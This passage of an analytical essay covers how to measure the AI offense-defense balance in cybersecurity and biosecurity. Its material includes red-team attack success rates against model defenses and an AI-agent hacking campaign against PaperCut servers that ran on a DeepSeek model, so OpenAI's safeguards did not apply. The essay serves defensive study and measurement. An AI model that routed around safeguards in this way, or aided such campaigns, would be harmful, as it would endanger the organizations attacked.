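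Keeping the test unchanged would not solve the problem. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan test because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Yearly results from that test would have kept showing attackers failing, even if they had found new methods the test did not include.

A better series would fix the attacker's budget and let the methods change. Each year, three independent teams could get 100 hours, $10,000, the best AI tools on public sale and a full description of the defense. Their success rate would show what an attacker with those resources could achieve that year. Using several teams would reduce the effect of one unusually skilled tester, and new secret scenarios would stop developers from training on the test. The organizers would need to adjust the $10,000 for inflation but not for cheaper AI, because the results should include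 its effect.

The teams should also run the old attacks on the new defense and the new attacks on the old defense. In the Shade results, the stronger attacker succeeded 91% of the time against Opus 5 and 56.87% of the time against Fable 5.1, so the newer model, Fable 5.1, had the better defense against it. If a series had used the earlier attacker on Opus 5 and then the stronger one on Fable 5.1, the success rate would have risen from 2.68% to 56.87% because the attacker had improved, but readers might have concluded that the newer model was easier to attack. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer, though, so these results do not show what an attacker with a fixed budget would have gained.

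Companies would have to keep old models and filters available for at least a year after replacing them. AISI could run the tests, since it already works with the leading developers, and could use open-weight models as permanent reference points. Statisticians track consumer prices in a similar way, comparing each year with the one before and gradually replacing the goods in the basket. Comparisons between neighboring years would be fairly reliable, but those over five or ten years would be much rougher because the errors in each step add up.

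## Counting real attacks and losses

A laboratory test can show that a ransomware crew could shut down a hospital, but not how many crews will try or how many hospitals they will reach. Researchers need records of actual harm to find that out. If AI has given attackers a large advantage, victims should eventually lose more money, more records or more days of service.

### Healey and Jain's framework

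Most of the security statistics that companies and governments publish are hard to interpret. Google observed 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. Like the fall in time-to-exploit, this increase could reflect either stronger attackers or faster patching.

Healey and Jain try to solve this by sorting existing data into threat (what attackers do and how hard they have to work), vulnerability (how weak the software is) and consequence (what the attacks cost). For each category, they list what should happen if defenders are gaining. For example, attackers should have to use harder methods, software should have fewer serious flaws, and incidents and losses should fall. They trust a trend more when several companies with separate data report it. They accept imperfect data because they want to know the direction of a trend, not its exact size.

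Their results, published in July 2025, were mixed:

| Category | Indicator | Change | Better for defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Time to detect and remove an intruder | Over 400 days in 2011, about 12 now | Yes |
| Threat | Breaches that depended on tricking a person | Down about 25% | Yes |
| Vulnerability | Scanned programs with none of the most critical web security flaws | 32% in 2020, 52% in 2025 | Yes |
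| Vulnerability | Share of Cobalt's test findings that were serious | 20%, then 11% | Yes |
| Consequence | Incidents that companies report each quarter | Up 650% in 15 years | No |
| Consequence | Median loss per incident | About 15 times higher than in 2008 | No |
| Consequence | Total ransomware revenue | Down 35% in 2024 | Yes |

The two worst figures come from Cyentia, a company that analyzes security data. Healey and Jain conclude that defenders have made progress on threat and vulnerability, but that the consequences of attacks remain high. They suggest that pressure on criminals may drive the weakest gangs out of business and leave fewer, more dangerous ones.

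The gains may also have gone mostly to large companies. According to Cyentia, companies with over $1 billion in revenue have become a third less likely to have an incident since 2008, while small businesses have become twice as likely to have one. The vulnerability figures come from companies that pay for scanning and testing, so those figures could improve while small clinics fall further behind.

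The fall in detection time is less reassuring than it looks because attackers have also become faster. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to start moving through a victim's systems after getting in. CrowdStrike calls that 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. A hospital that finds an intruder in 12 days instead of 400 has improved greatly, but it is still too late if the attackers need only an afternoon. The share of intruders that defenders remove before any damage occurs would be a better indicator than detection time.

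Several companies report the fall in detection time, but their averages all leave out intrusions that nobody found, because those have no detection time. Since the companies' data share this gap, their agreement is not strong evidence that intrusions are being found faster overall.

### The counts of 2026

Developers began disclosing far more flaws after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before the model appeared.

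In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This was still true on November 3, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, although the maintainers of the Linux kernel had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. The US government's list of exploited flaws did grow faster than before, gaining 246 entries by September 30, one more than in all of 2025. If that pace continues, the yearly total will rise by about a third, far less than the jump in disclosures.

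Diffusion advocates would hope to see that pattern, with defenders using AI to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. But for most of the period, developers controlled the best hacking models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only on August 28, so a quiet September is weak evidence about what happens once anyone can download such a model.

Other counts for 2026 disagree with one another. Stevenson collects most of them, including figures from the insurer Travelers and from Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that tracks data breaches. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* adds two polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos.

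| What was counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations named on ransomware gangs' websites (Travelers) | January to September | Up about 40% on the year |
| Ransomware attacks (Forescout) | January to June | Up 25% on the year |
| Attempted attacks per organization per week (Check Point) | October | Up 32% on the year |
| Data-breach reports published by US agencies (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse) | January to June | Down 16% on the year |
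| Separate breaches behind those reports (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse) | January to June | Down about 10% on the year |
| US adults who experienced a cyber incident (Epoch AI and Ipsos) | June to September | No detectable increase |

The ransomware figures are probably the best evidence of a rise, because each company compares its own series with the previous year. But gangs usually name only the victims that refuse to pay, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports that fewer now pay, which would lengthen the lists even if the number of attacks stayed the same. For example, if gangs attack 1,000 organizations a year and name everyone who refuses, a fall in the share that pays from 40% to 16% raises the number of names from 600 to 840, an increase of 40%. Some of the rise is probably real, though, because payment rates may not have fallen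 that far, and Pogorelec also reports more active gangs and a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter.

Check Point's figure includes many automated scans that only look for a weakness, so a hospital can receive twice as many attempts as before and suffer no more harm. The figure also varies a good deal from month to month. Gibson (2026), in *Risky GenAI use and ransomware see a rise in cyberattacks*, gives the October average as 2,550 attempts a week, 9% fewer than in September.

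The breach reports are also incomplete, because only 21 US states publish the reports they receive, and the public information on a third of breaches does not reveal the cause. A single incident can dominate the totals. In April, attackers broke into Canvas, an education platform that serves more than 8,000 institutions. They claimed to have the records of 275 million people, which is 80% of the 343 million exposures that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted for the half year. Public filings confirm only about 18,400 people, and using that number instead would cut the half-year total to about 68 million.

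A poll asks people directly, so its results don't depend on reporting rules, but it can miss a moderate change. Suppose two polls each ask 1,000 adults, and 10% of the first group report an incident. The second group's share would have to differ by about 2.6 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so a rise of a fifth, from 10% to 12%, could go undetected. Polls of individuals also provide little information about attacks on companies and hospitals.

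Investigators' reports became more worrying in the autumn. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC said on November 24 that it had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. This may be consistent with what officials had said three weeks earlier, because criminals who used to work by hand may have switched to AI, which would increase AI-assisted attacks without increasing the total. The NCSC published no count, so nobody outside the agency can tell how much of the rise comes from switching.

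In August, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had gone further and said that AI had moved the advantage from defenders to attackers (Kapko 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). Its main example was an attack on one customer, in which the attacker used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses in under ten hours. Unit 42 estimated that the same work would once have taken at least ten days. The case shows that attacks can be much faster, but one case cannot show how often this happens, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks.

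### The PaperCut campaign

The best-documented attack of this kind began on August 31, 2026. Since July, GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of decoy systems, had been following a server used in earlier attacks. It saw the server's operator, probably a Russian speaker, use AI to develop an attack on flaws in PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. PaperCut's developer had announced the flaws four days earlier.

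The attacker got into a real victim's server less than four hours after starting work and took full control of the victim's network just over two hours later. The next day, hundreds of AI agents began attacking other organizations. They broke into 11 in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used a DeepSeek model, so the safeguards in OpenAI's models did not apply. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which draws on files recovered from the campaign, also dates the start of the campaign to August 31.

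GreyNoise identified 395 victim organizations in 48 countries (Puerto Rico counts as one of the 48). It could not name the owners of some other servers. How large the campaign looks depends on what one counts:

| What to count | Number |
|---|---|
| Campaigns | 1 |
| Servers that the attacker entered | At least 440 |
| Organizations that GreyNoise identified | 395 |
| Servers from which the attacker took passwords or similar credentials | 280 |
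| Organizations whose whole network the attacker controlled | 12 |

The attacker took full control of only 3% of the identified organizations. It had not yet returned to all of the others when GreyNoise last looked, so the other 97% did not necessarily have good defenses. Where the attacker gained full control, it took between five minutes and about two and a half hours. Some of those victims had never patched flaws dating from 2021. In at least one other case, an ordinary web firewall stopped the attack.

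GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, install ransomware or sell the access. GreyNoise and its partners warned the victims, which may have prevented some harm. If so, the campaign would add hundreds of incidents to a count of break-ins but almost nothing to a count of losses.

The campaign is also compatible with the lack of a general rise in September. Travelers' figures average about 840 ransomware victims a month. Even if all 395 organizations had been listed on gangs' websites, they would have raised the nine-month total by only about 5%. A few more campaigns of this size every month, however, would cause a clear rise.

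Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools and other educational organizations, and only eight belonged to health or social care providers. GreyNoise thinks this mostly reflects who buys PaperCut. If the next flaw is in software that hospitals use, a similar campaign could hit hundreds of them at once. The number of hospitals attacked in a year may depend heavily on which program has the flaw, so a single year's change is hard to interpret.

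### What spoils the counts

A recorded incident is the last step of a process that can change at any point:

Recorded incidents = targets × successful attacks per target × share noticed × share reported

Only the number of successful attacks per target measures how dangerous attackers have become. Suppose that over 15 years the number of targets doubles, the share of attacks that victims notice rises from 40% to 60%, and the share of noticed attacks that they report rises from 20% to 30%. Recorded incidents would increase 4.5-fold even if each target were as safe as before.

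Cyentia's figures could include a large effect of this kind. Healey and Jain describe the increase in incidents both as 650%, which would be 7.5 times as many, and as 6.5 times. If the invented changes above applied, the 6.5-fold increase would mean that attacks per target rose by only 44%. Cyentia also found that a typical company had become 3.7 times as likely to have an incident, which suggests that much of the 6.5-fold rise came from having more companies in the data or more repeat victims. Even the 3.7-fold rise is hard to reconcile with small businesses becoming twice as likely to have an incident and the largest ones becoming less likely, unless medium-sized companies did much worse or the calculations differ.

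Median losses rose about 15-fold, but less than eightfold relative to the victims' revenue, so roughly half of the increase reflects larger victims. A risk adviser told Stevenson that insurance totals can also rise because more companies buy coverage. For a hospital, the most important harm is deaths, but Healey and Jain found no solid data on deaths from cyberattacks.

Better detection and stricter reporting rules usually make attackers look more successful. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will probably have this effect. From September 11, 2026, it requires makers of software and connected devices to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. They must also report severe incidents that affect the security of their products. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

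These duties should produce better dates for first attacks, since manufacturers can no longer keep quiet about an exploited flaw. But the duties apply only to manufacturers, so a hospital that loses its records to a stolen password does not have to report anything under this law. They also start in the same month that the NCSC gives as the start of a rise in AI-assisted attacks. Any count of exploited flaws that uses the new reports may jump in late 2026 even if attackers do nothing different. Statisticians could publish the count with and without those reports for the first few years to show how much the reports add.

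Deciding which attacks to blame on AI is even harder. In CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, "linked" could cover both a criminal who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note and one whose agents carry out the whole intrusion. A victim usually sees only the damage, but GreyNoise could identify the software and the AI model used in the PaperCut campaign because it was watching the attacker's own machines.

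Evidence of AI use also doesn't show that AI caused the harm, because no incident report records how much harm would have occurred without it. Attackers who used AI to shut down a hospital might have done the same a couple of months later without AI. According to the NCSC, the hacking software it sees exploits no new kinds of weakness and offers nothing that a typical attacker could not already get.

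A count of AI attacks could also be too low because some attacks may go undetected. The NCSC finds today's AI hacking software noisy and easy to spot, but warns that later versions may be stealthier. If they are, recorded AI attacks could fall while the real number rises.

A better series would follow the same 500 randomly chosen hospitals every year and count how often cyberattacks force them to divert ambulances. Diversions are hard to hide, so changes in detection and reporting would matter less. Using a fixed sample would keep growth in the number of targets from raising the count, and organizers could replace hospitals that close with similar ones. Investigators could record whether they found no sign of AI in each attack, AI-written text, AI help with single steps, or an intrusion that AI mostly ran. The series would still not show what would have happened without AI, but a rise concentrated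 in intrusions mostly run by AI would be much more informative than a headline about attacks linked to AI.

### Does a quiet history favor defense?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defense for long. The price of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, and terrorists now carry phones more powerful than IBM's computers from that decade. Yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The share of people who died in war each year varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend, despite the invention of tanks and aircraft.

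Tabarrok suggests that this is because attackers have to defend themselves too. An invader must hold the land it has taken, and a hacker needs good security to avoid getting caught or robbed. A technology that makes attack easier may therefore give neither side a lasting advantage. Tabarrok accepts that AI might be different but thinks that claim needs strong evidence.

This is a good reason to distrust predictions based only on what a technology could do. But the amount of harm is a poor measure of the balance, because people adjust to danger. They spend more on security when attacks get easier, and they keep less of value where they cannot protect it. By Tabarrok's own figure, the US military's cybersecurity budget grew about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or almost fivefold overall. If harm stayed level only because defenders spent that much more, defense had become much more expensive.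 War deaths are a poor measure for a similar reason. The First World War was famous for its strong trench defenses, yet it had one of the highest death rates in the series.

Critics also object that a stable long-run average can include terrible years. Deaths in war have varied by a factor of a hundred or more. A return to normal after a few decades doesn't help the people who die in the meantime, and a large enough catastrophe might prevent any return. Every historical record that people can study is one in which they survived, because otherwise nobody would be left to study it.

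A simple calculation shows how little a quiet period can rule out. Suppose one person thinks the chance of a catastrophic attack is 5% a year and another thinks it is 1%. If the years are independent, the chance of ten years without one is:

- 0.95^10, or about 60%, if the yearly risk is 5%
- 0.99^10, or about 90%, if the yearly risk is 1%

A quiet decade therefore favors the lower risk by only 1.5 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now give the lower one a 60% chance. It would take about 56 quiet years to favor it by 10 to 1. If the risk changed when capable AI agents arrived, only the years since then count, and two quiet years favor the lower risk by less than 1.1 to 1.

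One catastrophe in ten years would be stronger evidence about the yearly risk than none. Exactly one is about 3.4 times as likely if the yearly risk is 5% as if it is 1%. Advocates of a halt can fairly object that waiting for a catastrophe to measure the risk does nothing to prevent that catastrophe.

Common events can settle a disagreement much faster. Suppose one person expects cyberattacks to force 20 of the 500 hospitals to divert ambulances next year, and another expects 30. If 30 hospitals divert ambulances and the attacks are independent, that year's count favors the second person by almost 9 to 1. But if a single campaign like the one against PaperCut hit most of the 30, the evidence would be much weaker, because it would show only that one group had found one useful flaw.

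## Applying the measures to biological attack

Researchers can count ransomware victims every month, but biological attacks are too rare for counts to be as informative. Suppose ten groups have tried to start a pandemic and all have failed. The next group's chance of success could still be as high as 26%, since ten failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time at that rate.

That uncertainty matters because a single success could outweigh every earlier failure. If someone makes one attempt every ten years, with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. It falls to $1 billion a year if the chance is 0.1% and rises to $100 billion if the chance is 10%.

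Nobody can narrow the range by staging a realistic attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a trial could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, and that publishing its results could help attackers. Researchers therefore measure similar but harmless tasks. Governments also often classify what they know about hostile states.

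### What attack and defense would cost

Bengio and colleagues also report that in biosecurity "offence is currently favoured" and that AI may tilt the balance further. They base this on a single 2025 study by Casey Aveggio and three co-authors at RAND, a US research organization. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of the study, it identifies five differences between the two sides:

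- Pathogens spread exponentially, while people have to discover, test, approve, make and deliver a vaccine.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response staff cost billions.
- An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, along with the time and place, while defenders must prepare for all of them.
- An attacker can fail and try again, while one failure of defense could be catastrophic.
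- Defenders have more money, better facilities and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret.

Only the last difference favors defenders, and the RAND team expects it to shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. The other four favor attackers, but counting them does not measure how large the attackers' advantage is. Some of the differences are also less one-sided than they look, because attackers who fail may infect themselves or get caught, and defenders who miss an attack at one stage may still contain it at the next.

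The study's cost estimates give a rough ratio of attacker to defender costs. If the attack costs $500,000 and the defense $5 billion, the ratio is 0.0001, which heavily favors offense. But the attack figure seems to cover only making the pathogen, not failed attempts or secrecy, and the defense figure also includes protection against natural outbreaks. If a complete attack costs $10 million and only a tenth of the defense spending is for protection against deliberate attacks, the ratio rises to 0.02, and attack would still cost one-fiftieth as much as defense.

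The ratio also depends on the choice of defense. Vaccines made after an attack limit the harm but do not prevent the attack. If spending $50 million on checking orders for dangerous materials would stop the same attacker, the ratio would be 0.2. These amounts are invented, and nobody has published the full costs for either side. The direction of the RAND team's verdict is therefore plausible, but there is no sound basis for putting a number on it.

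The RAND study is about biology in general and does not focus on AI, so it supports the claim that attack is cheaper than defense, but not that AI has made it so. According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, Amodei has written that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", but also that future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense.

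### From first warning to vaccination

A software developer can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, but vaccine makers usually have to wait until they know the pathogen. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) lists the steps defenders must complete before the disease takes hold: detect the attack, identify the pathogen, and develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer the remedy.

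In 2021, the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines ready for large-scale production within 100 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency. The WHO declared one for COVID-19 on January 30, 2020.

| Event | Days after the declaration |
|---|---|
| The Mission's target | 100 |
| The UK authorized the first vaccine to have passed a full trial | 307 |
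| Half of the world's people had received a first dose | About 640 |

The target covers only part of the countermeasure time, which runs until a stated share of people are protected. If vaccine makers had met the target but distribution had taken as long as it did, half the world would still have waited more than 14 months. By the time half the world had received a dose, fewer than one person in 20 in low-income countries had.

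An AI model that designed vaccines instantly would barely shorten the 307 days. Scientists can design an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence, according to an article in War on the Rocks (2026). Its author co-founded a company that develops RNA medicines and discloses a commercial stake in the field. An AI model that sped up trials or manufacturing might shorten the 307 days a great deal.

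Slowing the disease can help more than hurrying the vaccine. Suppose there are 1,000 cases when the emergency begins, and the number doubles every week. If a vaccine took 100 days to make, there would be about 20 million cases by the time it was ready. If it took 50 days, there would be about 140,000. If it took 100 days but other measures slowed the doubling time to three weeks, there would be about 27,000. The calculation leaves out immunity and changes in people's behavior, both of which would slow a real outbreak.

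Early detection also helps defenders. If cases double every week, an alarm three weeks sooner means an eighth as many cases when the response begins. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposes a warning system that would sequence all the genetic material in environmental samples, so it would not depend on knowing which pathogen to look for. Officials could test such a system in drills with harmless markers and publish how many days it took to raise the alarm.

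These vaccine times do not fit directly into the margin (the adaptation buffer minus the countermeasure time), because the margin counts from when a capability first appears, while vaccine times count from the start of an outbreak. A publisher should report them separately. The margin does work for defenses that people can install before an attack, such as screening or cleaner air.

### Orders that suppliers should have stopped

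Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping. Residual attack success for this defense is the share of dangerous orders that still get through. Auditors can measure it much as banks test their computers. *The New Bioweapons* (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, 2024) describes how banks hire experts to break into their systems, try to transfer money and report the weaknesses.

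Two published results give very different residual rates. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders that good screening would have stopped, a residual rate of 95%. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that updated screening software flagged about 97% of the AI-designed sequences most likely to be harmful, leaving about 3%.

The MIT team tested how suppliers handled orders, and the Microsoft team tested how well good software could screen them. The two teams used different sequences, so the gap between 95% and 3% is only a rough guide to how much suppliers could gain from better screening. Both figures also cover only one step of an attack, since a customer whose bad order is filled would still need equipment and skill. An audit should also report how often suppliers delay legitimate research orders.

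Safeguards inside AI tools are a weaker defense. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study they cite, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools therefore had both high potential for misuse and no adaptation buffer left.

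### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

The best evidence about attackers comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

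| Result | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. The difference in the cell-growing task narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In an analysis that was not part of their original plan, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further on average, and their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 recorded steps.

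The trial was too small to answer its main question because the tasks were harder than expected. The organizers had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. With the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that there was no difference.

AI helped novices much more with biology work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

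Many people explained the weak laboratory result by tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that faulty plans were a further reason. With colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND, they reread the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis suggested that 56 people had planned the task correctly and that 12 of them (21%) had then carried it out successfully. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work, which raised the success rate to 41%.

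The models in the trial had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had started with a workable plan, and had succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better at the hands-on work. Still, the trial is a baseline for mid-2025 models and is weak evidence of how much today's models would help.

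Hands-on skill may also become less of an obstacle. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the instruments. People built the laboratory, supplied it and fixed some of its failures, and its developers did not measure whether it would help a novice. A repeat of the trial should include such equipment once outsiders can rent it.

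### Why a novice trial says nothing about defense

A trial of this kind can show whether AI makes an inexperienced person more likely to complete certain laboratory steps, but only if it includes an internet-only group for comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) criticizes an earlier study of AI and pandemics for not analyzing what a rogue individual could do without AI. Hong and colleagues provide that comparison, but they left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which are among the hardest parts for someone working in secret. They also didn't test experts, whom AI may help more or less than it helps novices.

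Nobody in the trial tried to stop the participants. No supplier refused an order, no health agency looked for an outbreak, and no vaccine developer got the same AI models. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but also helps health agencies detect outbreaks early enough to halve the harm from each success, expected harm from the same number of attempts falls by 30% (1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7). If AI does nothing for detection, expected harm rises by 40%, but the novice trial would have the same result in both cases.

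Researchers could run a matching trial for defenders. They could give the best AI models to half of a group of public health laboratories, send every laboratory harmless samples from an invented outbreak, and time how long each takes to identify the problem and recommend a response. The two trials would not produce a single ratio, but they would show which side's work AI speeds up more.

### What each camp makes of the evidence

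Advocates of a halt can cite the vaccine dates, which support PauseAI's argument that viruses spread faster than vaccines. PauseAI accepts that AI might also help create vaccines and medicines, but design is already the quick part, so that help may not arrive in time. However, the argument compares the virus with only one kind of defense.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI may make information easier to get, but that an attacker still needs materials, specialized equipment and hands-on skill before carrying out an attack. Governments can intervene at this stage without controlling AI, for example by improving the screening of DNA orders, tracking access to dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These defenses would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

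Skill is the least reliable of those three obstacles. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against treating inexperience in the laboratory as a security strategy, and the reanalysis of the trial supports that warning. Materials and equipment are better places to intervene because suppliers can refuse to sell them. But if 36 of 38 suppliers fill a bad order, this obstacle is weak in practice. A Halt advocate can fairly ask why anyone should spread more capable models before suppliers stop filling such orders, and a Diffusion advocate can answer that fixing this would cost far less than controlling AI.

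### Defenses that work against any pathogen

Attackers' freedom to choose a pathogen matters less if a defense works regardless of which one they choose. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines physical defenses of this kind, such as protective masks and cleaner indoor air. These work against many airborne diseases, including previously unknown ones, but would do less against a disease that spreads by food or touch.

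The effect of masks and clean air builds up with each round of infection. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, one case leads to about 9,500 new infections in the tenth round. If masks and clean air halve transmission, each person infects 1.25 others, and the tenth round has about nine new infections. If they cut transmission by more than 60%, the outbreak shrinks from the start.

These defenses are also easier to measure than vaccines. Officials can count how many nurses, power plant operators and food workers have a mask that fits, and how many buildings meet an air-quality standard. Researchers can test the defenses' effect on ordinary winter infections, which are common enough for a study to produce results within a year or two. For example, they could install air cleaners in 100 randomly chosen schools and compare sick days there with those in 100 other schools. This would provide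 evidence from real infections, although the result would not carry over exactly to an engineered disease.

### The proxy most worth tracking

The yearly audit of DNA suppliers is probably the best single proxy. In it, someone tries to get past a defense already in use, and the results are available within months. Even with only 38 suppliers, a fall from 36 filled orders to 28 would probably not be luck, whereas ten years without an attack would barely distinguish a yearly risk of 5% from one of 1%. Kapoor and Narayanan already name screening as a priority, and a Halt advocate who doubts that society will strengthen its defenses in time could use the results to test that doubt.

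Auditors would have to run the test twice to measure the effect of AI, with one team using the best available models and an equally skilled team working without them. A government agency should run the test so the testers have legal protection. The agency should publish how many suppliers it tested and what share of orders got through, and give the details only to the suppliers so they can fix the problem.

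The audit would miss attackers who do not need to order DNA, and it would not measure how well a country could contain an outbreak. The share of essential workers with a well-fitting mask would be a good second measure to track, because it is cheap to collect and does not depend on predicting the attack. Novice trials are worth repeating with each major generation of models as a warning about attackers, but they do not measure the balance between attack and defense. The 100 Days target is the hardest to track, because a real test comes only with a new epidemic.

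## Agreeing in advance how each camp will read the results

People can accept the same figures and draw opposite conclusions, as they do with the fall in time-to-exploit. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a similar split over AI companies' growing use of AI in their own research. Some observers see it as evidence that fully automated research is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

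More data will not end such an argument unless both sides first agree on what the data would mean.

### How a result should change a forecast

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose a certain result has a 60% chance of occurring if offense is favored and a 20% chance if defense is favored. The ratio is 3. To update a forecast, convert the probability to odds and multiply:

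new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If a result is three times as likely when AI favors offense as when it favors defense, it should triple each camp's odds that offense is favored. A Halt advocate who starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, moves to 12 to 1, or 92%. A Diffusion advocate who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, moves to 3 to 4, or 43%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 49. Two more independent results with the same likelihood ratio would bring them to 99% and 87%.

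Now suppose the Diffusion advocate thinks the same result is three times as probable if defense is favored. The Halt advocate still moves to 92%, but the Diffusion advocate drops to 8%, and the gap grows to almost 85 points. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and more results of the same kind would widen the gap.

The two camps clearly start from different assumptions, but they can still agree on a likelihood ratio. In theory, they might not need new evidence if they started from the same assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people who start from identical assumptions, and know each other's final probabilities, cannot disagree. It also notes that identical starting assumptions are doubtful in practice.

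A single percentage can also suggest more knowledge than a person has. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* describes a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and only looking at the die would narrow that range. Someone similarly unsure about AI could record a range, such as 60% to 90%. A result with a likelihood ratio of 3 would shift that range to 82% to 96%.

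### Writing the agreement

An agreement needs seven steps:

1. Write the claim, including its domain, attacker, defender, goal, AI level and date.
2. Name the measure and the source of the data.
3. Record each side's forecast.
4. Agree how probable each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false.
5. Set a date for reading the result, and decide what happens if data are missing.
6. Choose who collects the data and who judges the result.
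7. State which policy each side would support or drop after each result.

The first step is hard because the two sides may not share a crux. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes how AI might transform the world within a few years by automating AI research. The writer Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, treats AI's ability to improve itself as a crux. Kapoor and Narayanan, responding to him in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after their thesis, think that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. Evidence about self-improvement might therefore move one side much more than the other.

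Compromise can also produce a weak test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this risk in a joint project by rival theorists of consciousness. The theorists may have to settle for experiments on peripheral points to find ones about which every theory makes a prediction. Similarly, both camps might agree to count phishing emails, even though the count would hardly change anyone's view of open-weight models.

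For the sixth step, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) offers advice from scholars who had run experiments with their opponents. The advice is to choose a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust and to write an agreement that serves "almost as a contract". One arbiter analyzed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, to avoid favoring either side.

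The seventh step shows whether the measurement is worth paying for. If each side would support the same policies whatever the result, they may learn something from it, but it will not help settle their dispute over policy.

### A complete agreement about the margin

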